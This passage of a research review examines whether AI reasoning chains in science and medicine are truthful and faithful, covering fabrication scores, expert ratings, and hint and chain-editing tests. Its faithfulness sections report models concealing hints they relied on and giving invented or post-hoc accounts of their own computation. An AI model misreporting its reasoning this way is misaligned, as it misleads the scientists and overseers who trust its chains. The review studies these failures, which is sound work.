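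Raters might notice more if they had to judge individual claims, which a general coherence score does not require. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) includes a rubric of this kind for comparing two models' chains about a protein. In one example, a chain quotes the protein's full sequence and identifies a basic region, but then claims there is a pattern typical of proteins that switch genes on and off. The evaluator has to decide whether such a claim puts a real feature in the wrong place or invents one.

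### A chemistry assistant compared with human experts

Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, compared a model with professional medicinal chemists. They trained Magistral Small, a general reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, on 30,820 examples of molecular properties and reactions. Five evaluators rated responses from the model and the chemists on 5-point scales. The evaluators knew the source of each response in one round but not in the other, which used different responses.

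| Scale | Model, source known | Model, blind | Human, source known | Human, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Synthetic feasibility | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chemical creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning quality | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In Malikussaid and Nuha's study, the model's scores fell on all five scales when evaluators did not know the source, while the human scores hardly moved, so the gap in accuracy grew from 0.2 to 0.4. This contradicts their conclusion that the gap between model and human narrows under these conditions. The evaluators may have scored the model more generously when they knew it was a model, or the second batch of responses may have been weaker.

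The blind ratings also covered explanation and chemistry separately. The model did not differ significantly from the human experts on reasoning quality, which covers logical coherence and depth of explanation, but the experts did better on scientific accuracy, feasibility and usefulness. The gap between explanation and chemistry was wider for Magistral Small before the extra training. It scored 3.2 for reasoning but only 2.5 for accuracy and 2.1 for feasibility, and one comment was that it "proposes elegant but impossible routes". A reader who judged the answers by their explanations would overrate both versions.

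Malikussaid and Nuha call their evaluators medicinal chemists when reporting the results, but the evaluators they list are three pharmacists who specialise in regulatory affairs and quality assurance, a chemist in research and quality assurance, and a computational chemist. They had relevant training, but none is listed as a specialist in synthesis, which many of the questions were about.

The paper also prints a chain from an early test of Magistral Small as an example of transparent reasoning. The task was to make a molecule more soluble in water. According to the chain, the molecule has a naphthalene core (two fused benzene rings), a carboxylic acid and two methoxy groups, each an oxygen atom bonded to a CH3 group. The chain recommends replacing one methoxy group with piperazine, a ring that contains nitrogen. The model then gives the new structure:

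`CC(=O)Nc1ccc2cc(CN3CCN(C)CC3)ccc2c1`

The string includes the naphthalene and the piperazine ring. But the new molecule should also retain the carboxylic acid and the other methoxy group, which together need three oxygen atoms. The string has only one, and it belongs to an amide, `C(=O)N`, that the chain does not mention. The string therefore represents a different molecule from the one the chain describes. This mismatch is similar to the missing oxygen-oxygen bond, but Malikussaid and Nuha do not remark on it. Such mismatches can warn readers only if they compare the chain with the answer.

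In a longer case study, the fully trained model planned a 15-step synthesis of part of halichondrin B, a complex natural product. An expert judged that chemists could carry out the plan "with minimal modifications". In the published part of the chain, the model chooses a crotylborane to join two large fragments of the molecule. That reagent adds a four-carbon group to an aldehyde, so the step as written would not join the fragments. The mistake may be easy to fix, but it is hard to spot among confident remarks about selectivity, temperature and protecting groups.

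Expressions of doubt in a chain can also warn the reader. Malikussaid and Nuha found that the trained model's output expressed low confidence in 78% of the cases where it made a basic error in writing a structure. For subtler errors, such as implausible reactions or wrong three-dimensional arrangements, the output expressed suitable doubt in 42% of cases. A chemist would need warnings more for these subtler errors, because software can catch most of the basic ones.

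### Chains that resemble a chemist's reasoning

Some researchers compare the content of a chain with the way a chemist would work. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) used software to generate ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules, and tested general rather than specialist models on it. Three reasoning models answered 50% to 57% of the questions correctly at their highest settings, compared with 3% to 7% for models without reasoning. Runcie and colleagues report evidence for every type of task that the reasoning "mirrors that of a human chemist".

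The evidence for this resemblance comes from reading excerpts. When asked to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms, OpenAI's o3-mini appeared to turn the SMILES string into a network of atoms and search it. When given two different strings for the same molecule and asked which atoms corresponded, it appeared to start with a rough description of the molecule and then look for distinctive non-carbon atoms, much as a chemist might.

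Runcie and colleagues caution that such excerpts may not describe the method that produced the answer. Of the models they tested, only DeepSeek-R1 showed its raw chain, and the others gave a filtered summary. The results also raise some doubt about whether o3-mini searches a network of atoms. It was much less accurate at finding the shortest path when the string for the same molecule was written in an unusual order. The network is identical either way, so the model's success depended partly on the string. The model may still have used the method in the excerpt, since it could have struggled to turn the unusual string into a network.

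Zhao and colleagues draw a similar inference from a multiple-choice question about the product of a reaction. ChemDFM-R's chain identifies a carbamate ester, notes that chemists use this group to protect amines, infers that the reaction removes it, and looks for the option that fits. The researchers conclude that the model worked out the mechanism rather than eliminating options. But their only evidence is that the chain doesn't mention eliminating options, and elsewhere they warn that multiple-choice questions let models take this shortcut.

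Narayanan and colleagues asked chemists to grade the faithfulness of ether0's reasoning chains. Five evaluators, four with PhDs and one working towards a PhD, each assessed 15 chains. One criterion, "faithful", required the model to reach its answer from the chain alone, without sudden leaps. Chemists can spot a leap by reading the chain, but a chain without leaps may still have had no effect on the answer. Finding that out takes an intervention test, in which someone changes the chain or the question and checks whether the answer changes.

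### Cases from biology and astronomy

BioReason-Pro, a successor to BioReason, predicts what proteins do. Arc Institute's announcement, *BioReason-Pro*, describes the model as "showing its work like a peer" and explaining how it reached its conclusion. In the preprint, *BioReason-Pro*, experts preferred the model's descriptions of proteins to those in UniProt, the standard public database, in 79% of cases. According to CBIRT (2026), the experts were 27 molecular biologists who reviewed 162 proteins without knowing where each description came from and could consult the literature.

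This design is stronger than the chemistry ratings because the biologists had independent evidence and could not favour a source by name. However, they were comparing descriptions of proteins, so the 79% shows that they liked the model's output, but not that its reasoning chain helped them to judge it.

*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) then tested what the predictions depend on. BioReason-Pro receives a numerical representation of the protein's sequence, along with text that includes predictions from another model, GO-GPT. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the sequence for 14,102 human proteins and left the text unchanged, the accuracy score changed by only 0.001. When they combined inputs from different proteins so that the evidence conflicted, the model followed GO-GPT's predictions 99.7% of the time. In these conflicts,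 its reasoning chains also discussed functions missing from its final predictions.

A biologist who reads the chain as if it were a colleague's reasoning may therefore be reading an elaboration of GO-GPT's draft. The description could still be accurate and well written, which would explain why the biologists liked it. But they couldn't rely on the chain to predict what would happen if the draft were wrong.

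In astronomy, *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (2025) describes a test of Gemini, a general model, on images of transients, which are objects that appear or change brightness. Gemini classified each transient and described what the images showed. Professional astronomers rated the explanations for 200 transients. The average coherence score was above 4, and scores were higher where the classification was correct.

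That link suggests that a poor explanation might alert a reader to a wrong answer. Alternatively, the astronomers, who saw the transients as well as the descriptions, may have recognised a wrong classification for themselves and marked down its explanation for that reason. To tell these possibilities apart, some astronomers would have to judge the classifications without reading the explanations.

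## Are the statements in a reasoning chain true?

Many statements in chemistry reasoning chains are false. Li and colleagues used software to check the functional groups that four reasoning models named in their chains. Even for the best model, about one in seven of the named groups was not in the molecule. The software could check each claim separately because a functional group is either in a molecule or not. The expert ratings of ChemDFM-R and Chem-R cannot provide a similar error rate because each rating covers a whole response.

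### How the software checks a claim

The software separates the chain from the final answer and searches the chain for names of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule, using a prepared list that includes synonyms. Each group on the list has a pattern of atoms and bonds. A chemistry program called RDKit, rather than a language model, decides whether the group is present by looking for this pattern in the molecular graph, which represents the molecule as a network of atoms. The pattern for an amide includes a nitrogen atom next to a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Aspirin has no nitrogen, so RDKit finds no amide in it.

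The software looks in every place that could justify the claim, which depends on the task:

| Task | Where the software looks for the group |
|---|---|
| Write a molecule that fits a caption | the caption, the model's molecule, the correct molecule |
| Write a caption for a molecule | the molecule in the question |
| Find ingredients for a target molecule | the target, the model's ingredients |
| Design or edit a molecule as instructed | the starting molecule, the instruction, the model's molecule |

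A claim counts as a fabrication only if the group is in none of these places. This is a generous test. If a model is asked to write the structure of aspirin, which has no amide, but discusses an amide and then writes a molecule that contains one, the answer is wrong but the claim counts as supported.

When the task is to write a molecule from a caption, the software also ignores functional groups that the chain mentions only as ingredients, because some captions describe how the molecule forms. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ChemDFM-R correctly describes a molecule as the product of joining a thiol group to a carboxy group. The reaction uses up both groups, so a search of the product would find neither.

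### How the fabrication score works

Li and colleagues give each chain a score for "extrinsic reasoning fabrication", or ER. Suppose the software finds $m$ claims in a chain, and let $g_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ has support and 0 if it has none. The unsupported share $u$ and the score are

$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \min(100,\; k\,u).$$

The constant $k$ is 75 for writing a molecule from a caption and 60 for the other tasks.

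Take the invented chain about aspirin, which named an ester, a carboxylic acid, a benzene ring and an amide, and suppose that the task had been to write aspirin from a caption. One claim in four is false, so $u = 0.25$ and

$$\mathrm{ER} = 75 \times 0.25 = 18.75.$$

On any other task the same chain would score 15. In fact 25% of its claims are false, which neither score matches. Even if all four claims were false, the score would be only 75 or 60, depending on the task. False claims about the class of molecule, such as calling aspirin a steroid, carry a similar penalty, so a score can't always be converted exactly into a percentage of false claims.

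ER is useful for comparing chains on the same task. The per-claim fabrication rate is a better measure of how often a model makes things up. It is the percentage of named groups that have no support, counting each group once per chain.

### Results for four models

Li and colleagues tested Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether0 and a small general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on twelve tasks. In three of them, the models had to generate molecules from 3,300 captions, describe 3,300 molecules, and propose reactants for 5,007 target molecules. The other nine tasks were design or editing problems with 500 questions each.

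The models' average ER scores ranged from 7.6 to 26.4. All the chemistry models fabricated claims, though much less than the general model did. The lowest fabrication rate was about 14% of claims. Chem-R's was 22.6%, even though Wang and colleagues had given its teacher model the correct functional groups.

The task also matters. Chem-R's average ER was 6.7 for writing molecules from captions and 15.1 for finding ingredients. Dividing by $k$ suggests that roughly 9% of the claims were false on the first task and 25% on the second. This is probably because captions often name functional groups. The model can repeat those names in its chain, and the software accepts any group the caption names. For the ingredient task, the model gets the target as a SMILES string and must work out the groups.

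### Do true chains go with right answers?

A chemist might hope that a model that gets the molecule right has also described it correctly. For Chem-R, this is only slightly more likely than when the answer is wrong. On the 3,300 captions, 41% of its answers were exactly right, and about 31% of those right answers came with at least one fabrication. Li and colleagues also report that 35% of all the chains on this task contained a fabrication, so the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

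| Chem-R's answer | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Not exactly right | 37% | 22% | 59% |
| **Total** | **65%** | **35%** | **100%** |

Checking the chain for fabrication should not much change a chemist's mind about whether one of these answers is right. Before the check, the chance that the answer is right is 41%. It rises to 43% (28 out of 65) if the software finds no fabrication, and falls to 37% (13 out of 35) if it finds one.

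ER scores also had little relation to whether an answer was right, averaging 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. The correlation between ER and being exactly right was within 0.02 of zero, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship. It was also weak for describing molecules (−0.04) and finding ingredients (−0.05). On the design and editing problems, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its chain contained a fabrication.

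The generous test may hide part of the relationship. When the answer is right, the model's molecule and the correct molecule are the same, so the software can look for support for a claim only in that molecule and the caption. When the answer is wrong, it can also search the model's incorrect molecule. A chain that consistently describes the wrong molecule therefore passes if the model then writes that molecule. But this cannot fully explain the weak correlation, which also appeared when the task was to describe a molecule. In that task, the software checks claims only against the molecule in the question.

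A model can be right despite a false claim in its reasoning if the claim has little influence on the answer. Li and colleagues' intervention tests suggest that this is true of the names of functional groups. A chemist who confirms a model's answer in the laboratory has therefore not confirmed the explanation that came with it, and would have to check that separately before repeating it in a paper or a patent application.

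### Can confidence or length reveal a false chain?

A model that gives a different answer every time is probably guessing, and researchers have used this to detect made-up answers. Li and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, grouped the equivalent ones and calculated the semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten agree and increases as the responses spread more widely across the groups.

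The models' average entropy ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.37, while their overall error scores, which cover both chains and answers, differed several-fold. A scientist therefore cannot find the most truthful model by picking the most consistent one. However, this comparison covers only five models, the four released ones and a retrained version of Chem-R. A particular model's chains could still be less truthful on questions where its answers vary widely. Checking for that variation seems unlikely to help much, since even a correct answer reveals little about its chain.

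Chain length is also an unreliable sign of fabrication. Among the released models, those that wrote longer chains generally fabricated more, and the model with the longest chains had the worst score. But the retrained Chem-R fabricated far less than the original, with chains of about the same length.

### What the software misses and what chemists miss

To test the software, one of the researchers, who has expertise in chemistry, reviewed 257 of its extracted claims without knowing which model wrote them or whether the software had accepted them. The researcher confirmed that 249 (96.9%) were real claims. This shows that the software seldom misreads a sentence, but the review did not measure how many claims it overlooks. The software ignores descriptions of a group that use words not on the list, so a chain in which it finds no fabrication may still contain one. The overlooked claims could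 be false more or less often than the extracted ones.

A bigger limitation is that the software checks only which structures are present. The aspirin chain also included the claim that carboxylic acids give up a proton in water, but its score would have been the same if the claim had been that they take one up. The software also doesn't check whether a reaction mechanism makes sense or whether a true statement is relevant. *Beyond Chemical QA* (Hao Li, He Cao and colleagues, 2025) breaks chemical problems into steps that add, delete or substitute part of a molecule, which could make more of the argument checkable.

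Two of the ChemDFM-R chains that Zhao and colleagues publish contain different kinds of mistake. In one, the model is asked to name a molecule from its SMILES string. The chain mentions "a secondary amine linkage", but the molecule has no secondary amine. One of its two nitrogen atoms belongs to an amide, and the other to a sulfonamide, a group in which nitrogen is bonded to sulfur. The model still gives the correct name, which ends in "butanamide". Zhao and colleagues praise the chain's analysis of the functional groups as comprehensive and do not mention the error. Software could catch it if its pattern for an amine excludes amides.

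In the other chain, ChemDFM-R describes a molecule that contains a thioester, a group with a sulfur atom where an ordinary ester has an oxygen. The chain correctly mentions the thioester but calls it "deprotonated", meaning it has lost a hydrogen ion. The sulfur and oxygen atoms of a thioester have no hydrogen to lose, and the string contains no charges. The answer also calls the molecule a "conjugate acid", a form that still has its proton. The claim would pass a search for functional groups because the thioester is there. A chemist could notice the mistake, but Zhao and colleagues do not comment on this one either.

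Chemists rated ChemDFM-R's reasoning chains 4.52 out of 5 for chemical correctness. The rating covers the knowledge and logic in the whole chain, so it can reflect mistakes that the software cannot detect. But the chemists did not have to list the claims or check each one against a structure. A chemist who noticed one wrong group among seven could reasonably still give a 4, and one who missed it might give a 5.

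The tasks also differed. Most of the ten questions in the expert assessment asked for an explanation, whereas Li and colleagues' tasks were to write or describe molecules. ChemDFM-R may make more true statements when it discusses well-known chemistry than when it has to identify groups in an unfamiliar string. The high ratings and the fabrications are therefore compatible. To compare the two results directly, chemists would have to mark every false statement in the chains that the software checked.

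### Why two medical studies seem to disagree

Medical researchers mostly rely on people or language models to score the reasoning, because a patient has no equivalent of a molecular graph to check it against. Two studies from 2026 did this with general rather than specialist models and reached apparently opposite results.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models the records, including scans and laboratory results, of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and wrote down their reasoning. A jury of three language models then scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more.

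Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. The models had to ask for test results one at a time and propose diagnoses and treatments in each of three rounds. The models' mean accuracy was 56.3%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the reasoning chains of the 17 models that showed them in full, gave 91.1% of the chains at least 6 out of 10, a threshold other researchers had proposed for high-quality reasoning.

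The studies differ in several ways that could produce this contrast:

| | Bassett and colleagues | Braitsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the judges scored | a justification requested with the diagnosis | the full reasoning chain |
| Standard for good reasoning | agreement with the specialists' reasoning | a rubric for well-expressed reasoning |
| Information about the case | the model's output and the reference answer, but no patient notes | the clinical scenario |
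| Comparison with accuracy | case by case | averages for each model |

The most important difference is probably the standard for good reasoning. Suppose a model correctly reports a patient's sudden weakness and loss of speech, but concludes that the cause is bleeding in the brain when it is actually a clot. Every finding in its reasoning is true, but Bassett and colleagues would still give the reasoning a low score because it argues for a different cause than the specialists' reasoning does. Under the rubric that Braitsch and colleagues used, it could score highly for summarising the findings, explaining them and considering alternatives.

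A model could reach the right diagnosis but support it with a blood test that the patient never had. Bassett and colleagues' jury could not check the claim against the patient's notes, so it might score both the diagnosis and the reasoning highly if the invented result fitted the disease.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the jury saw the specialists' reasoning or only their diagnosis, but either way the scores for diagnosis and reasoning would be linked. If the jury saw only the diagnosis, it had little else to judge the reasoning against. If it also saw the specialists' reasoning, an argument for the wrong disease could not match that reasoning well. Errors by the specialists would also link the scores, because a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose points on both. This probably happened in some cases, because when senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the models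 and the specialists disagreed most, nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists.

The reasoning score may also not measure reasoning alone. The jury's scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, higher than the 0.66 between the jury's scores and those of the original human panels. Some of this difference may arise because averaging three judges makes the jury's scores more stable, but its two scores may also partly reflect the same judgement. Agreement between humans was lower still. When a second panel scored the reasoning in 30 cases, its scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the original panel.

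A model could recognise a disease from a familiar pattern and then write the textbook argument for it. Both scores would be high, because this after-the-fact justification would resemble what a specialist would write. The close tie between the scores therefore does not justify Bassett and colleagues' conclusion that it "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The contrast in Braitsch and colleagues' study is also weaker than it looks. They write in their abstract that reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the two correlated moderately (0.56) across the 17 models. The 56.3% is an average for all 32 models, not only those whose chains Claude scored, and it combines the diagnosis (66.6%), the list of alternative diagnoses (43.6%) and the treatment (58.8%). The models lost many of their points for lack of detail. In one case they correctly identified acute myeloid leukaemia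 but received only partial credit because they left out the exact subtype and the risk category.

Scores for alternative diagnoses differed widely depending on the standard used. When Claude scored this part of the chains with the rubric, the average was 89% of the maximum. When other language models compared the alternatives in the answers with expert-approved lists, the average was 43.6%. The two figures cover different sets of models, but a gap this large suggests that a discussion of alternatives can look thorough while missing the ones that experts consider important.

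The rubric is adapted from R-IDEA, which medical educators developed to assess doctors' admission notes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that R-IDEA measures how well reasoning is written down, not whether that reasoning led to the answer. They also describe a study by Rao and colleagues of 21 models, which did best at the final diagnosis and worst at early reasoning about the possibilities. Correct diagnoses can therefore follow poor reasoning in medicine too, although correct diagnoses and good reasoning were closely linked in the Johannesburg study.

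### True statements and missing information

Claude also looked for errors in the blood cancer chains and found them in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. Invented information was rare. This suggests the chains were much more truthful than Chem-R's, but the comparison is rough because a language model may miss false statements that an exact search would catch. The medical task also made it easier to be truthful, because the models received findings in plain words and could repeat them.

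The larger problem was missing information. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last, when choosing a treatment required genetic results. Claude judged errors against the information the model had obtained by that point, so a chain could score well even if the model had not requested a decisive test.

Jiang and colleagues report that language models' long answers fail more often by omission than by fabrication, and that early clinical studies suggest the same. In one of these, Ismail and colleagues had clinicians write weighted checklists for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. A doctor who checked every statement in such an answer might find nothing false, and would need to know what a safe answer should include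 to notice what was missing.

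## How can anyone tell whether a chain reflects the model's computation?

Researchers check whether a chain is faithful by altering the question or the chain and observing the effect, or by examining the model's internal activity while it writes. They have done most of this work on general-purpose models, usually with multiple-choice or mathematics questions.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain

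Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four criteria. The invented chain, in which aspirin is an acid because its carboxylic acid group gives up a proton in water, can fail each of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the aspirin chain could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | The model would still answer yes if the chain denied that there was an acid group |
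| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | The model answers yes because of the name "acetylsalicylic acid" |
| Completeness | The chain gives every critical cause | The model uses both the group and the name, but the chain mentions only the group |
| Soundness | The reasoning is correct | The chain claims that carboxylic acids take up a proton |

Causal relevance applies to single steps in a chain, and causal dependence to its conclusion. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, someone adds a false line to a question about a triangle, saying that its sides add up to 32 cm. The model might still apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, then copy 32 from the added line. Its steps would be mostly right, but its answer would not depend on them.

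Soundness should not be a criterion for faithfulness. A chain that accurately reports bad reasoning is still faithful, as when a model invents an amide group in aspirin and so counts a nitrogen atom that isn't there. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent. They write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary.

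They also give examples of real failures. In one, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its chain was actively misleading because it looked like an ordinary derivation, while an analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. A chain can also contain an error that the model silently corrects. For example, it may give the long side of a triangle as 16 cm but later add 13 cm, so the final answer is right even though the written steps don't lead to it.

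In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. It wrote this explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about chains. Barez and colleagues consider a chain that omits such a shortcut incomplete rather than false, and think it could be useful once someone has validated it.

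### How many papers depend on faithful chains

Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought. They used GPT-4o to classify each paper on a five-level scale, based on excerpts. In 18.6% of the papers, the method depended on the chain being an account of the model's computation, and in another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment did. Together, these 21.7% rest a central claim on chains being faithful. A further 15.2% presented chains to people as explanations but did not base a method or claim on them.

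Besides the 14 of 35 medical papers, the survey found the assumption in 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robotics and 3 of 13 on law and finance. The medical rate is 40%, but with so few papers the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 25% and 55%. The figures also depend on how the papers are classified. The earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 of 1,000 papers overall and 16 of 42 in medicine. Both versions suggest that the assumption is common, and the later one found no decline over time. The survey does not show how often the assumption was wrong, because that would require testing the papers' models.

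### What each test can prove

| Test | What researchers do | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a clue to the question and look for it in the chain | The chain omits something that changed the answer |
| Early stop | Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The model did not need the rest of the chain |
| Inserted error | Change one step and let the model continue | The answer depends on that step, if the error carries through |
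| Replacement | Swap the chain for dots or for another chain | The answer depends on something in the chain |
| Internal activity | Predict the answer from the model's activity, or alter that activity | The answer was available before the chain stated it, or the activity influences it |

None of these tests can prove that a chain is faithful, since a chain may pass one and fail another. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

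A negative result can also mislead. If either the acid group or the name is enough for the model to answer yes, removing the group from the chain won't change the answer, even if the model was using it. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models often have such backup routes. Editing a chain may also produce text unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change because the text is strange rather than because the missing step mattered.

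### Planting a hint

In a typical hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added note, such as "a professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the note probably caused the switch, and a complete chain should mention the note.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. They wrote prompts in which the correct option for every example question was in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, but their chains never mentioned the pattern. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1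 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions covered many academic subjects and included 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that answer after a hint in words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain acknowledged relying on the hint.

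| Hint | Chains that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average across all cases was 69.7%, but models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size made little difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

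The chains were least likely to acknowledge the hints most like those found in ordinary use. A chemist may well mention a colleague's opinion or return to an earlier answer in the same conversation, but is unlikely to paste in a stolen answer key.

Chains also acknowledge correct hints less often than incorrect ones. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Redwood Research (2026) found this in all thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because researchers can test a correct hint only on a question that the model got wrong, and the model may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint. When the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points. For the newest closed models, the results are based on summaries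 of the chains rather than the raw text.

Words related to the hint appear even less often in final answers than in chains. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for such words in both the chains and the answers of the twelve open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases where a model gave the hinted answer, the words appeared only in the chain, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The first figure may be too high because the list included common words, such as "source" and "evaluation", that can easily appear in a long chain by chance. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B used words from the list in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its answers.

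Most hints do not change the model's answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of trials, often without mentioning the hint. Earlier studies counted these chains as faithful, although the trials did not test whether the chains would disclose a hint that influenced the answer. Counting them as unfaithful would be just as unfair, because a chain that omits a hint with no effect has not left out a cause of the answer.

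### Does leaving out a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Scores on hint tests depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave 74.4%, the search followed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models when scored by the search and panel combined (98.9%), but seventh when scored by Claude (68.3%).

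The disagreement was largest for the professor hint, where the two scores were 97.3% and 53.9%. The phrase search accepted any chain that said what the professor believed, while Claude judged whether the chain relied on that belief. Reasonable judges could disagree about a chain that reports the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds.

The choice of judge may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, although Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed. The Redwood Research team got close to Chen and colleagues' figure when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but a much higher one when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same chains. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within a study, though even then the ranking can depend on the judge.

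*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a deeper objection, that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. To support this, Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains omitted at least 80% of the hints that changed the answer. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful chains.

One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so those chains affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint. Another test retrained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains in each setting contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This shows that the step reflects something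 the model uses, but not that writing it down made any difference.

They also asked whether more chains would reveal the hint. If a model writes $n$ chains that follow the hint and $c$ of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of $k$ chains includes at least one mention is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor hint and $k = 16$, this chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose as $k$ increased when the hint was a black square beside the suggested option or an answer in the metadata.

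Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, but a scientist usually reads only one chain. If each chain has a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is $1 - (7/8)^{16} = 0.88$. The same result could therefore come from a model that leaves out the hint seven times in eight. The flat lines for the other hints don't show that a different process is involved, because a very low chance of a mention would also produce them.

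Their best evidence comes from swapping chains between questions. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain that the model wrote in response to it. The effect of the hint then has two parts:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{through the chain} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

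Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original question and chain, 0.3 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.5 when only the chain comes from the hinted run. The hint's direct effect is 0.2, and its effect through the chain is 0.4. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect through the chain in all three small models, even though the chains did not mention the professor.

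A chain that helped produce an answer is more than an after-the-fact justification, even if it doesn't mention a hint that shaped its argument. But the reader can't tell that the hint had any influence. If a chemist's remark leads a model to list only the evidence for one structure, the chain may accurately show the evidence that led to the answer without showing why the model left out the rest. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that omitting a hint does not make a chain worthless, but Barez and colleagues are right that the omission is dangerous for someone who relies on the chain to detect bias.

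Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of models than of people, who also give tidy reasons for decisions they made in other ways. They argue that in critical fields people's reasons can be checked against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain without checking it. They add that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity but not a colleague's thoughts.

### Changing the chain

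Researchers use hint tests to find what a chain omits, and other tests to check whether its text affects the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that the chain's influence varied greatly from task to task.

Newer results suggest that the variation follows difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters.

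| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
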